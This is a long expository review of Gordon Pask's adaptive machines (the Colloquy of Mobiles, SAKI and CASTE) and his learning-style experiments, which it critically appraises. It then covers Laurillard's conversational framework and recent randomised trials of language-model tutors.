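Long visits to the Colloquy would not have proved much about mutual adaptation, because visitors could feel that a machine was responding to them personally when it was applying one fixed rule. Edward Ihnatowicz's Sound-Activated Mobile, one of the most popular exhibits in the same show, was a flower-shaped head on a jointed spine that leaned towards people who talked, sang or clapped. Its circuits did little more than compare the sound reaching a left and a right microphone. It learned nothing about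 visitors, yet it held their attention more easily than the Colloquy did.

Pask himself asked the right question: "Did they interact with, or merely act upon, the mobiles?" He could have gathered evidence by timing visitors. If visitors were learning the signals, their tenth attempt to get a sound from a female should have taken less time than their first. If the mobiles were learning too, a visitor who behaved the same way throughout should also have got quicker results, as with the gramophone. No such measurements are on record, so the Colloquy remains good evidence that machines can be designed to coordinate with one another through light and sound, but very weak evidence about people and machines adapting to each other.

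### The 2018 replica

In November 2017, Paul Pangaro and the designer TJ McLeish set out to rebuild the Colloquy for its fiftieth anniversary, working with students at the College for Creative Studies in Detroit. *How we learned*, on the Colloquy of Mobiles website, describes the process. Five students studied the photographs, films and flowcharts, proposed explanations of what they saw, and wrote six scenarios of how the mobiles interacted. Seven others used the scenarios to build a prototype, while McLeish made a working model at one-sixth scale. The full-size replica went on show in May 2018.

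The team soon discovered that Pask's paper was unreliable. Besides the reversed branch in the flowchart, Pangaro and McLeish found that the plan and side view of the mobiles put parts in the wrong positions, and that the paper's description of the males' sensor positions was "simply wrong". They could correct these errors from surviving photographs and films, but they had no similar record of the inside of the control circuits. Watts had died, and in early 2018 they had been unable to trace Dowson.

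Even the size is slightly uncertain. Rosen gives the original as about 5 by 4 metres, while the website gives the replica as 10 by 12 feet, or about 3 by 3.7 metres. The figures may measure different things, such as the frame and the floor space.

Pangaro and McLeish reproduced the shapes, movements and timing as closely as they could, and used modern electronics and software for the rest. The replica shows that the sequence of signals can work as a complete system, which nobody could be sure of from a paper that contained mistakes. It does not show that the 1968 machine worked that way, because the team had to choose a version that worked wherever the documents were wrong or incomplete.

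The team were also admirers of Pask, and they accepted the long visits as fact. Pangaro and McLeish write that first-person accounts confirm that the exhibit kept people there for hours. One of their two sources for this is Pask's own 1982 book, which also contains his story of the dancing visitors.

The replica's makers received Dowson's account only after they had finished the replica. In September 2019, *Colloquy 2018 is going to Centre Pompidou and ZKM* (2019) announced that they had his 2005 exchange with Rosen, which included details of the mobiles' behaviour, especially their sounds. No audio recording of the original seems to survive. The makers were then raising $15,000, partly to bring the software closer to what Pask had intended. The replica went to the Centre Pompidou in Paris for an exhibition due to open in February 2020, and the ZKM Center for Art and Media in Karlsruhe agreed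 to house it permanently.

In *Colloquy Featured in INTERACTIONS MAG* (2020), the project reprints a magazine notice that describes the mobiles as conversing with one another and with humans "to express desire, competition, and satisfaction." The notice repeats Pask's description, and the replica gives no new support for it. The replica does make the description much easier to test properly than it was in 1968, because software now runs the mobiles. A gallery could record every flash and answering sound, switch off the females' memory on alternate days, tell half the visitors how the signals work, and see who gets an answer and how soon.

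## SAKI, the adaptive keyboard trainer

Musicolour's lights stopped responding to a pianist who repeated herself. Pask's next machine, the Self-Adaptive Keyboard Instructor (SAKI), also dealt with boredom, but it had a practical purpose. It trained people to operate key punches, which made holes in cards for data-processing equipment to read. Until the 1970s, offices needed many key-punch operators, most of them women.

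According to Horwood's *Does interactivity require multimedia?*, Pask, his wife Elizabeth and Robin McKinnon-Wood designed SAKI in 1955. They applied for a British patent in May 1956. The American patent, Pask's *Apparatus for assisting an operator in performing a skill*, was granted in 1961 and belonged to Solartron, the electronics company that sold the first machines.

Pask argued in the patent that an operator gets bored if the work comes too slowly or the machine gives too much help, and discouraged if the work is too fast or too complicated. A private tutor keeps the pupil between boredom and discouragement. Time's *Electronic Schoolteacher* reported the makers' claim that human teachers cannot observe each pupil closely enough to do this unless they are extremely good. Pask also rejected grading exercises by their average difficulty. In a 1958 article quoted on Hack Education, Audrey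 Watters's site on the history of education technology, he defined difficulty as "something which this particular trainee finds difficult", and added that it could change from moment to moment.

### What the trainee sees and what the machine records

The key punch had twelve keys, which the operator worked with one hand. She pressed one key for a digit and two for a letter. For example, the top key and 1 together made an A.

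Bird and Di Paolo's *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines* gives the fullest account of how SAKI trained its users. The trainee sat in front of a display with four lines of 24 characters, and a light moved along each line to show which character to punch next. Below the display was a panel of lamps arranged like the keys, and the lamp for the correct key lit up as a cue. The light moved on when she pressed the right key or ran out of time. At first the machine went slowly and the cues were bright.

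SAKI recorded her performance on each character with a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. The capacitor charged from the moment she pressed the right key until the next character was due. If she had two seconds and found the key after half a second, it charged for a second and a half. If she never found the key, it did not charge. The charge therefore depended on both her accuracy and her speed.

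A higher charge reduced the time allowed for that character and made its cue dimmer and briefer. But the shorter time limit also gave the capacitor less time to charge, which kept the difficulty from rising indefinitely. If the trainee started making mistakes, the machine allowed more time and brought the cue back. It also repeated the line on which she had been slowest. By the end of the training there were no cues, every character had the same time limit, and she had to maintain a preset speed and accuracy.

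In an early prototype, the difficulty of every character depended on the trainee's average for the whole line. Her performance oscillated because the task was alternately too hard and too easy. The builders solved this by adjusting the difficulty of each character separately.

Stafford Beer, a management cybernetician who worked closely with Pask in the 1950s, described a version that showed him one digit at a time in a small window. When he found a digit difficult, the machine showed it more often and more slowly. Horwood describes a later version for personal computers, which also measured how evenly the trainee typed. The program replaced letters she typed accurately and evenly with harder ones, and letters that gave her trouble came up more often. If her performance was in between, the program rearranged the exercise without changing its difficulty.

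### Two keys over six rounds

This example uses an invented rule that is simpler than SAKI's circuits but depends on the same quantity, the time left over after a correct press.

After a correct press in time: new limit = old limit − half the time left over
After a wrong or late press: new limit = old limit + 0.4 seconds

The time limit never goes below half a second, which corresponds to 7,200 keystrokes an hour. The cue lamp is fully bright when the limit is 2 seconds and goes out when the limit reaches 1 second. The trainee already knows where the 7 is but has to search for the 3.

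| Round | Limit for 7 | Lamp for 7 | Time taken | Limit for 3 | Lamp for 3 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 s | 100% | 0.6 s | 2.0 s | 100% | 1.6 s |
| 2 | 1.3 s | 30% | 0.5 s | 1.8 s | 80% | 1.4 s |
| 3 | 0.9 s | off | 0.5 s | 1.6 s | 60% | late |
| 4 | 0.7 s | off | 0.5 s | 2.0 s | 100% | 1.4 s |
| 5 | 0.6 s | off | 0.4 s | 1.7 s | 70% | 1.3 s |
| 6 | 0.5 s | off | 0.4 s | 1.5 s | 50% | 1.3 s |

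By round 3, the trainee no longer gets a cue for the 7 and does not need one. The 3 becomes too hard in the same round, so the machine restores the full two seconds and the bright lamp. In round 6 she finds the 3 with less time and a dimmer lamp than when she failed, which is evidence that she has learned something.

If the sequence used the time limits for the 7 on both keys, she would be late on the 3 in every round after the first. If it used the limits for the 3, she would spend nearly three-quarters of the time allowed for the 7 waiting for the next character.

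The best-known teaching programmes of the time avoided this problem by letting students set their own pace. Kay, Annett and Sime (1963), in *Teaching Machines and their use in industry*, describe the linear programmes of the Harvard psychologist B. F. Skinner. Everyone worked through the same short items in the same order, in steps so small that students seldom made a mistake. The programmes also withdrew hints gradually, but at the same points for everyone.

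A student can reasonably take as long as she likes over a subject like spelling, but a key-punch operator has to learn to work fast. A programme that waits for her does nothing to hurry her, which was a good reason to have a machine that adjusted the pace.

Linear programmes did adapt to students in one way. Authors tried them out on typical students and rewrote the parts that failed, so Kay and colleagues could say that to this extent "the students write the programme." But these revisions helped only later students, whereas SAKI adjusted to the trainee using it.

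### Did SAKI train people faster?

Pask himself reported the main figures in *SAKI: Twenty-five years of adaptive training into the microprocessor era* (1982). According to Bird and Di Paolo, he wrote that a novice could reach an expert's 7,000 to 10,000 key depressions an hour in four to six weeks, with two 35-minute sessions each working day. According to Hack Education, his figures were one session a day for four to five weeks to reach 7,000. The first schedule adds up to 23 to 35 hours of practice, and the second to 12 to 15.

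Both accounts also repeat Pask's estimate that SAKI cut training time by 30 to 50 percent. He called the figure "slightly arcane" but thought it was, if anything, conservative. Neither account gives the number of people he tested, the length of the ordinary course, or the number of errors either group made, so the saving remains only a claim by the people who made the machine.

Beer's account is also weak evidence, because he was one person and a friend of Pask's. He reported that he started as a complete novice and was punching eight keys a second after 45 minutes. That would be 28,800 keys an hour, almost three times the top of Pask's range for experts. Bird and Di Paolo think he was probably doing only single-key exercises, and he may also have been reporting a short burst.

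Sales do not help much either, since Pask complained that some customers bought SAKI as a status symbol and did not use it for training. Horwood reports that Solartron is said to have sold over 200 machines. Cybernetic Developments, which bought the rights in 1961, sold or leased about 50. Watters writes on Teaching Machines, the site for her book, that an American firm, Rheem, seems to have made SAKI too.

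Horwood is enthusiastic about SAKI, but he worked for its official distributor and gives no results from a controlled trial. He describes one outside evaluation, by an organisation he could not name, which judged the software unsuitable for teaching touch-typing. The program's records, which the evaluators had forgotten to erase, showed that one of them had used it for less than five minutes and the other for less than two. If Horwood's account is right, they used SAKI too briefly to judge how well it taught.

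The question is harder to answer because machines that adapted much less also saved time. Kay and colleagues, psychologists at the University of Sheffield with no stake in SAKI, collected 42 studies comparing programmed instruction with ordinary teaching. Programmed instruction was faster in 13 of the 14 that measured learning time. In one case, 60 billing clerks using printed workbooks needed an average of 26 classroom hours, compared with 40 for earlier trainees. This 35 percent saving is within the range Pask claimed for SAKI, although a workbook cannot change its pace or hints.

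Kay and colleagues warned that the novelty of the machines might explain part of the gain and that failures might have gone unreported. They also found no conclusive evidence that any system was better than another, and left the comparison of highly adaptive machines with simpler ones to future research.

SAKI's timetable might also explain part of the training time SAKI saved. Baddeley and Longman (1978), in a study of typing training for British postal workers, pointed out that researchers had almost completely neglected the amount of training per day. If SAKI's trainees practised for 35 minutes at a time and the others had long classes, the comparison would not separate the effect of the machine from that of short sessions.

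A fair test would need two groups with the same keyboard, lamps and hours of practice. One group would use SAKI normally. Each trainee in the other group would get the pace and cues recorded from a trainee in the first, so the machine would change but not in response to her. Only the difference between the groups would measure the value of adapting to the individual.

A 1964 study came close to the right kind of experiment but had no adaptive group. *Explorations in the Automation of Sensorimotor Skill Training*, a report for the US Naval Training Device Center, describes how a computer taught people to send letters and numbers on a five-key keyboard, pressing several keys at once. In the main series, 18 women trained for five days in three groups of six. One group received puffs of air on the fingers they had to use, another saw lights, and the third learned from a printed sheet.

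None of the three methods proved better than the others, but telling trainees their results helped whichever method they used. With only six people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. Still, if lights that show the right key are no better than a printed sheet, any advantage of SAKI's lamps would have to come from how they faded. The report left adaptive training to future research.

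A little evidence supported Pask's more general principle that a task should be neither too easy nor too hard. Writing on adaptive trainers in 1967, Gaines described a 1964 experiment by Hudson in which people tended to train better at medium difficulty than at an easier or harder level. Gaines knew of SAKI, which had been on the market for about ten years, but he called Hudson's the only major experiment reported so far.

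### Who adapts to whom?

SAKI and the trainee adapt to each other. Practice changes how quickly she finds the 3, and her performance changes the charge that determines how the machine next presents the 3. Pask described them as two systems, each too changeable to measure on its own, that settle into a stable relation that can be measured. An observer can tell how well she is doing from the pace she can keep up.

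SAKI could adapt only how trainees reached a target speed and accuracy set by their employer. Trainees could affect what happened next, but they could not change the target. Bird and Di Paolo identify this as the main difference from Musicolour, where the pianist and the machine could settle into any pattern. Horwood's version let the organisation using it customise the exercises and adjust how quickly the program responded.

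SAKI's model of the trainee was also very limited. Suppose two people are slow on the 3, one because she forgets where it is and the other because she has a stiff finger. SAKI would give both of them more time and a brighter lamp, although the lamp only helps the first. Horwood classes SAKI with programs that adapt to a pattern of responses, not with those that diagnose the reasons for a wrong answer. Joan, the heating engineer, could find out why Martin was wrong by asking him. She also changed her own account of thermostats after listening to Carol, whereas a trainee who found a better way to hold her hand could not teach it to SAKI.

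Beer summed up his session as "you are being conditioned." A fully trained operator always presses the same key for the same character, so in von Foerster's terms SAKI turned her into a trivial machine, at least while she was at the keyboard. But an operator who wants the job also wants to hit the right key without thinking.

The trainee's goal could differ from the employer's. After watching people use his machines, Pask concluded that they wanted a stable relationship with the machine more than any particular score. An operator who prefers a comfortable relationship at a slower speed can get one, at least for a while. Under the rule in the example, if she presses the 7 late on purpose, the machine gives her another 0.4 seconds. It cannot distinguish reluctance from difficulty, because both result in a late press. Her employer can overrule her by making her practise until she reaches the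 required speed, but this doesn't change her preference.

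## Pask's learning experiments

SAKI gave a slow trainee more time without finding out why she was slow. In the 1970s, Pask and his colleagues at System Research, especially Bernard Scott, studied how people learn subjects in which the reason for a mistake matters more, such as biology and probability theory. In *Styles and Strategies of Learning*, Pask (1976) reviewed the group's earlier experiments and described two new series. He claimed that students remember a topic if they have had to explain it and derive it from other topics, and that they learn far more from teaching that follows their own way of working than from teaching that goes against it. These claims need separate tests, because a student might remember what she has explained whether or not the teaching was matched to her.

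### CASTE and THOUGHTSTICKER

A student using CASTE first explored the entailment mesh by asking for information about topics. She then chose an aim, the topic she ultimately wanted to understand, and one or more goals on the way to it. For instance, a student whose aim was conditional probability might first take joint probability as a goal.

To finish a topic, a student had to pass the machine's version of teachback. If she failed, she could study a demonstration and try again. INTUITION, a similar system the group used in schools, recorded every step of each student's 18 to 26 hours of work, so Pask could see the route she took as well as her final score.

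According to the Cybernetics Society, Scott was instrumental in developing CASTE and THOUGHTSTICKER, the program that subject experts used to build meshes. Pangaro later worked on THOUGHTSTICKER for his doctorate, using a formal logic meant to keep different topics distinct. For example, if an author derives both a circle and an arc from a compass and a plane, the mesh must include something more to distinguish them.

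In *THOUGHTSTICKER 1986*, Pangaro (2001) writes that the program's mature 1986 version had all the components of a modern web browser, about ten years before the Web became popular. He is judging his own software, and making a subject easy to navigate does not necessarily help people learn it.

### Holists and serialists

For experiments published in 1972, Pask and Scott invented two families of animals, the Clobbits and the Gandlemullers, which no student could have studied before. Students had to learn how the animals were classified by anatomy, behaviour and feeding habits. Some students, whom Pask called serialists, asked narrow questions, such as which kind of Gandlemuller had no "sprongs". They settled one topic before moving on to the next, and had little idea about the topics they had not reached.

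Others, whom he called holists, asked about broad relations, such as whether one group had more kinds with mounds than another. They pursued several goals at once and often had correct beliefs about topics they were not yet working on. Some holists also made up descriptions. One student remembered the Gandlemullers discovered first as gentle, and those discovered later as aggressive and with fewer mounds. The material did not mention temperament or order of discovery, but these inventions helped the student tell the animals apart.

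In CASTE, students became one type or the other and stuck to their strategy even if it wasn't working, unless they got strong advice or changed subject. Pask recognised that his method helped to cause this, because the requirement to understand every topic and the restrictions of the apparatus pushed students to extremes. In ordinary study the difference was a matter of degree, so he used the milder terms "comprehension learner" and "operation learner". Comprehension learners readily pick up the overall picture but may be unable to apply it, for instance to classify a specimen. Operation learners pick up rules and details but may not see how they fit together. Versatile students can do both.

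The group also devised a written test, the Spy Ring History test, to sort students without putting them through CASTE. Students memorised lists of paired names. The pair Boris and Abel, for example, meant that Boris could send messages to Abel. The lists covered five dates between 1880 and 1900. Afterwards, a comprehension learner could typically say what had gone wrong with the spy ring around 1885, while an operation learner could trace the routes from one spy to another in 1890. Among 23 students who took the test and later used INTUITION, those with higher comprehension scores tended to behave more like holists.

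Pask found that some students habitually worked step by step because they felt they ought to, although they could not reach an understanding that way. He blamed schools, which mostly present material in sequence and set examinations that reward recalling it in sequence. These students had adapted to their teachers, so matching a text to their habits would have made things worse.

### Matched and mismatched texts

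The largest experiment involved 62 students from two polytechnics, in groups of 32 and 30. Each student spent 20 to 24 hours on it, in sessions of five or six hours.

The students first studied a subject in their own way, using slides and information cards, and stated a purpose for each thing they did. The first group studied Clobbits and the second studied the menstrual cycle. Pask classified the students as comprehension learners or operation learners based on what they did. Comprehension learners worked on about three cards at a time, and operation learners on fewer than two. Comprehension learners also tested ideas that combined several features, which operation learners hardly ever did.

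In later sessions, each student worked through two programmed texts, one that matched her way of learning and one that did not. The first group read about Gandlemullers and the operon, a set of genes that a cell switches on and off together. The second group read about the operon and probabilistic inference. These are the average test scores, in percent, with six to nine students behind each one:

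| Text | Operation learners, matched | Operation learners, mismatched | Comprehension learners, matched | Comprehension learners, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandlemullers (group 1) | 91 | 33 | 91 | 46 |
| Operon (group 1) | 91 | 35 | 90 | 47 |
| Operon (group 2) | 92 | 35 | 93 | 39 |
| Probabilistic inference (group 2) | 98 | 33 | 94 | 43 |

The original seems to reverse the figures 90 and 47, so this report gives them in the order that fits Pask's statement that every student did better with the matched text.

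The design is good because both kinds of student tried both kinds of text, so neither a better text nor better students could account for the result. But the differences are too big to be easily believed. For operation learners reading about Gandlemullers, the matched and mismatched scores differ by almost nine standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. By comparison, half a standard deviation is a substantial gain in education, and the average heights of men and women differ by about two.

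Pask's team prepared both versions of the texts, set the tests and sorted the students. While the students were studying freely, the experimenter could persuade them to adopt a strategy they were able to carry out. The team also rejected the fewer than one in ten students who settled on no strategy. All of this would make the two types look more distinct than they are in an ordinary class. The team may also have made the mismatched texts unusually hard to follow.

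An earlier experiment with CASTE helps to separate the benefit of matching from the harm of mismatching. Students learned probability theory in one of four ways:

| How the student moved through the subject | Students | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed strategy that did not match hers | 8 | about 31 |
| Her own choice | 10 | 52 |
| Fixed strategy that matched hers | 8 | 61 |
| Advice from CASTE that adjusted to her | 10 | 96 |

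The matched students scored nine points more than those who chose for themselves, but the second group's scores varied so widely that this difference could easily be chance. The mismatched students did much worse than either group. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an unsuitable route does harm than that a suitable one helps.

Students scored highest when CASTE adapted during the lesson, using what it had learned about each student to recommend suitable procedures and keep the student's uncertainty within limits. This is the closest of Pask's learning experiments to a test of mutual adaptation, since the student's choices and CASTE's advice affected each other. But CASTE both recommended procedures and managed uncertainty for these ten students, so it is unclear from the scores which of the two mattered. No group received advice recorded from another student's session for comparison,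 so the gain might also have come simply from getting plenty of advice.

The texts, by contrast, did not adapt to what the student did. An experimenter picked one for each student in advance.

### Later research on learning styles

Pask's way of sorting learners was one of many. Coffield and Moseley (2004) checked 13 models of learning styles against a set of minimal criteria. One model places people on a scale from intuition to analysis, while another has four separate styles. A teacher who wants to match her lessons to her pupils would first have to choose a model.

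Researchers have tried many times to show that students learn more when teaching matches their style, but most attempts have failed. In one, software tested students' cognitive style and gave them matched or mismatched lessons. The matched students did slightly better throughout, but the difference could have been due to chance.

These results do not directly refute Pask, because most researchers used other classifications and none put students through CASTE. But his own classification has been hard to use outside his laboratory. When a researcher gave a short questionnaire to several groups of postgraduates, a different question separated holists from serialists each time.

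Pask's texts may also have been more restrictive than ordinary lessons. A programmed text fixes the reading order, and his sessions lasted for hours. A holist with an ordinary textbook can turn to the last chapter to see where the argument is going, and a serialist can skip the overview. If students can correct a mismatch themselves, researchers would find little or no benefit from matching, even if some students do badly when they can't change the order. Pask's figures don't show whether this explanation is right, and his team's involvement remains a simpler one.

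### Do students remember what they teach back?

Pask tested his claim about memory on the same 62 students. Each did a real teachback on one text and what he called an ineffective teachback on the other. The routine was similar, but the ineffective version required only correct answers. Pask then expressed the student's score on a later test as a percentage of the score before the teachback.

Group averages ranged from 84 to 116 percent after a real teachback and from 38 to 71 percent after an ineffective one. Pask reported that every student did better after the real one. In an earlier experiment with fewer than ten students in each group, those who had done a real teachback scored over 25 out of 30 on a retention test, compared with 16 for the others.

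The evidence for teachback is better than the evidence for matching. The ineffective version of teachback controlled for the attention students got from the experimenter, which a comparison with no teachback would not have done. Pask's figures account for all 62 students, so he did not leave out those who struggled to explain themselves. He also assigned students to each kind of teachback before testing their memory.

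Pask's measure of memory is less satisfactory. It expressed a student's later test score as a percentage of the score before the teachback, so a student who scored 30 both times would count as 100 percent, while one who went from 90 to 72 would count as 80 percent, although she still knew far more. Averages above 100 mean that students knew more after the teachback than before it, so the figures mix what they remembered with what the teachback taught them. The tests also emphasised explanation, which the students in the real teachback had just practised.

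Extra time could also explain the advantage. Pask gave no times for the two kinds of teachback, but he did for INTUITION. Eleven students had to explain each topic to it, while two groups of ten only had to answer multiple-choice questions. One of these two groups also had a mesh without analogies between topics. The students who explained averaged 96.5 percent on a written test, compared with 68 and 67 percent for the other groups. They also spent less time on each topic, about 9 minutes rather than 12 or 13.

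More time therefore cannot explain this result, but how Pask selected the students might. He picked the eleven, all sixth-formers at one grammar school, from 56 users because school timetables had spoiled many of the other records. He did not say how he assigned students to the three conditions.

The multiple-choice students also made mistakes that a correct answer can hide. Pask called one kind globetrotting. A student might say that a termites' nest is like an anthill and an anthill is like a city, but be unable to say how the organisation of an anthill applies to a city. He called the opposite mistake improvidence. A student might learn the equations for an electrical oscillator and then learn mechanical oscillators from scratch, although the same equations govern both.

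Pask predicted that comprehension learners would be prone to globetrotting and operation learners to improvidence. The Spy Ring test supported this only weakly, with correlations of 0.30 and 0.26, so a student's style accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in either kind of error. He also reported that neither error occurred when students had to explain and derive every topic. This is partly true by definition, because the system did not let students finish a topic until they had corrected such errors.

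Other research supports a more modest version of the claim about memory. Psychologists have found in many experiments that people remember material longer if they practise recalling it than if they reread it. Students also tend to understand a text better if they explain it to themselves or somebody else. The gains are usually much smaller than Pask's, and it is hard to tell how much of the benefit of teaching comes from the recall it requires. To test whether teachback adds anything, an experimenter would have to compare it with the same amount of time spent on recall. None of this depends on knowing whether a student is a holist, so explaining would still help even if the theory of styles were wrong.

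### Teaching students to change their approach

Pask also tried training students to learn differently, which is almost the opposite of matching. A student who only gets texts that suit her has little reason to develop another way of working.

He ran a pilot with 24 students from two school sixth forms and a college of education. He asked them to imagine that they had missed every lecture of a course called Cosmic Processes and had an examination that day. They had a couple of hours to read extracts from authors including Carl Jung and Ludwig Wittgenstein. Each student then marked which of 35 topics she could explain, drew lines between those she thought were related, and took the examination. Over the next session or two, the students looked at computer drawings of their own networks and learned how to organise a subject and spot globetrotting. They then repeated the exercise with new texts.

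The average examination score rose, and the students' networks became better connected. Performance usually fell in a comparison group of a dozen paid volunteers who got no specific training. The two groups were small and Pask did not report assigning people to them at random, so the volunteers may simply have been less interested.

Students' results also varied widely around the average. Eight of the 24 did well from the start and were already versatile. Another three did worse after the training. All three leaned towards operation learning, their second networks split into small fragments, and they became less confident that they could explain the topics. The training may have disrupted their step-by-step habit before they had learned anything to replace it.

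## From Laurillard's conversational framework to language-model tutors

In 1972, Pask published *Anti-Hodmanship*, a report on computer-aided instruction. A hodman carries bricks to a bricklayer, and Pask complained that teaching programs handled subject matter in much the same way, delivering a piece, checking that the student had taken it, and going back for the next one. He wanted the student and the computer to discuss how the pieces fitted together, which was the purpose of CASTE.

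CASTE was a laboratory system, and lecturers who liked the idea needed a way to plan an ordinary course. Diana Laurillard gave them the conversational framework, which she set out in 1993 and revised in *Rethinking University Teaching* (Laurillard, 2002) and again in a 2012 book.

### Laurillard's framework

*Laurillard Conversational Framework* (Davis and Francis, 2021) lists the framework's four main parts: the teacher's concepts, the student's concepts, a learning environment the teacher constructs, and the student's actions in it. Discussion, adaptation, interaction and reflection connect the parts.

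Joan's lesson on thermostats contains all four activities. She explains why the room overshoots, and Martin says that he blames the boiler (discussion). In response, she sets him the task of halving the heating rate in the computer model (adaptation). He does so, and the temperature still swings (interaction). Martin then revises his idea of the cause, while Joan thinks about what he did and decides to show him the radiators (reflection). Teacher and student both change what they do next, and the discussion and the results of practice affect each other.

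A University of Glasgow course page quotes Laurillard's description of complex learning as "a continuing iterative dialogue between teacher and student" that reveals how their conceptions differ. It traces her ideas to Pask and to the psychologists Lev Vygotsky and Jean Piaget. Her more recent slides, *The Conversational Framework* (Laurillard, 2026), also show students exchanging ideas and practice, so Carol and Martin could do for each other some of what Joan does for them.

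Laurillard kept much of Pask's theory. Her levels of concepts and practice correspond roughly to his L¹, where participants discuss why a topic holds, and L⁰, where they explain how to do it. Her learning environment serves the same purpose as his modelling facility, and she kept the requirement that each side's ideas be open to the other.

Laurillard left out the parts of Pask's conversation theory that made it exact. Her framework has no entailment mesh to show which topics follow from which, and no rule that a topic is finished only when the student has explained and derived it. Pask also gave both participants the same structure, so either could be a person or a computer, whereas Laurillard gave the teacher and student different roles and treated technology mainly as a way to support their exchanges.

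These omissions made the framework easier to use but harder to test. A lecturer can use it to see that a recorded lecture conveys ideas to students but returns none from them. Unlike Pask's account of teachback, however, the framework does not predict how much more students will remember if they can send ideas back. It guides lesson design, but a course that follows it may still teach badly.

For decades, computers could provide practice much more easily than discussion, because they could not follow an explanation in the student's own words. Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict how a text will continue, can reply to almost anything a student types, but this does not guarantee that students learn from the replies.

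### With the tutor and without it

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place in about fifty classrooms in the autumn of 2023 and included four 90-minute mathematics sessions. One group practised with GPT Base, an ordinary chat window connected to OpenAI's GPT-4. Another used GPT Tutor, which, according to Knowledge at Wharton, included material from teachers and was designed to give hints instead of answers. The rest had their textbooks and notes.

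During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48 percent higher than the textbook group, but in an exam without the program they scored 17 percent lower. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used it as a crutch. The hints in GPT Tutor removed most of the harm, but *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), which discusses the trial, warns against reading this as a gain. Students did better while using GPT Tutor, but there is no good evidence that they knew more mathematics afterwards.

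The practice score measures how the student and the program perform together, and the exam score measures how the student performs alone. In Pask's terms, GPT Base and the student easily reached agreement, because the student often gave the program's answer and was not asked to derive it.

The joint score may be the one that matters for skills like long division, because these students will have such programs at work. That argument is weaker where the person has to notice that the program is wrong, and it assumes that she keeps trying when the program is no help. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes three experiments by Liu and colleagues in which AI assistance improved people's performance in mathematics and reading, but left them less persistent and less successful on later tasks without it. The paper's own study of millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform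 finds that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and the knowledge they built. The study had no random assignment, so it is weaker evidence about causes than the Turkish trial, but it covers nearly three years of ordinary use.

Greg Kestin and colleagues reported a much better result in 2025, from undergraduate physics. They used a crossover design, in which each student takes both kinds of lesson, so that differences between students cancel out. They compared the AI tutor with a demanding alternative, active-learning classes in which students work on problems instead of listening to a lecture. Students learned more with the AI tutor, and according to *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning*, they also took less time and felt more engaged. But Kestin's team had built teaching guidance and structured content into the tutor, so the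 result is weak evidence about ordinary chatbots. The test also came immediately after the lesson.

### AI tutors against human tutors

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of LearnLM, a language model that Google trained further for teaching. The trial took place in mathematics lessons at five British secondary schools, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. A pupil who got the first question of a unit wrong received either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. Eedi's learning platform randomly assigned each chat to a person or to LearnLM, whose messages a human tutor could edit before the pupil saw them.

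| Pupils who succeeded | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any question after the help, same topic | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The bottom row is the most interesting because it concerns a new topic. Supervised LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better than a human tutor, but the plausible range runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The first two rows mostly show that a chat is better than a written hint at correcting a mistake the pupil has just made, while either kind of tutor made much less difference to the next unit.

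The trial cannot show how LearnLM would have done alone, since the supervisors changed about a quarter of its messages. Google and Eedi also had an interest in the outcome. Another system, Tutor CoPilot, gives humans more control by leaving the human tutor in charge of the conversation while the model suggests what to say.

*StudentBench*, a trial from the summer of 2026, tested AI tutors without a human supervisor. Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026), at the company Handshake AI, recruited students to prepare for the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate school. The 2,383 people in their analysis each took a 27-question test, spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor, or watching unrelated videos, and then took a second test with new questions and no help.

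The AI-tutored students gained about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or one and a half to two more correct answers. Their average gain was 0.6 points smaller than that of students with human tutors, well within the difference of up to about 4 points that Northcutt and colleagues had defined as equivalent. Equivalence also held for the mathematics half of the exam alone, but not for the verbal half.

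The comparison is less reliable than the number of participants suggests. Only 140 sessions had a human tutor, and some of these shared a tutor, so they provide less independent information than 140 separate pairs would. Northcutt and colleagues also point out that they had no group of students who only worked through practice questions. An hour of practice might account for much of the 6 points. They also did not test anyone weeks later, so the study does not show whether the gains lasted.

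### Five months in Taipei

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial, at ten high schools in Taipei, that tested adaptation more directly. Every student in a Python course had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which held back answers until the student had made a real effort. Half the students worked through practice problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard. For the other half, a program chose the difficulty of each problem based on how the student was doing.

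The program continually updated its estimates of where the student started, how good she could become at the topic, and how fast she was learning. A language model supplied evidence by reading her code and chats and judging how many serious attempts she had made. This mattered because beginners rarely get a program right the first time, and a typing error is weak evidence of what they understand.

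An invented example with two guesses shows how the estimate changes. Suppose the program initially rates a student as equally likely to be a fast or a slow learner. A fast learner would solve the next problem in one serious attempt 80 percent of the time, and a slow learner 20 percent of the time. If she solves it in one attempt, the odds that she is fast rise to 4 to 1. If she does the same on a similar problem, they rise to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94 percent. The real system kept many such guesses, simulated what each might lead to, and picked the problem that began the most promising sequence.

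At the end of the course, 770 students took a written exam without devices. Those with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher. Beginners gained about 0.2, and students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Chung and colleagues equate the average gain with six to nine months of schooling, but this is only a loose comparison because they borrow yearly rates of progress from research on schooling in general.

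The gain is much smaller than those Pask reported for matched texts, but far more believable, because it comes from hundreds of students in ordinary schools who took an externally graded exam.

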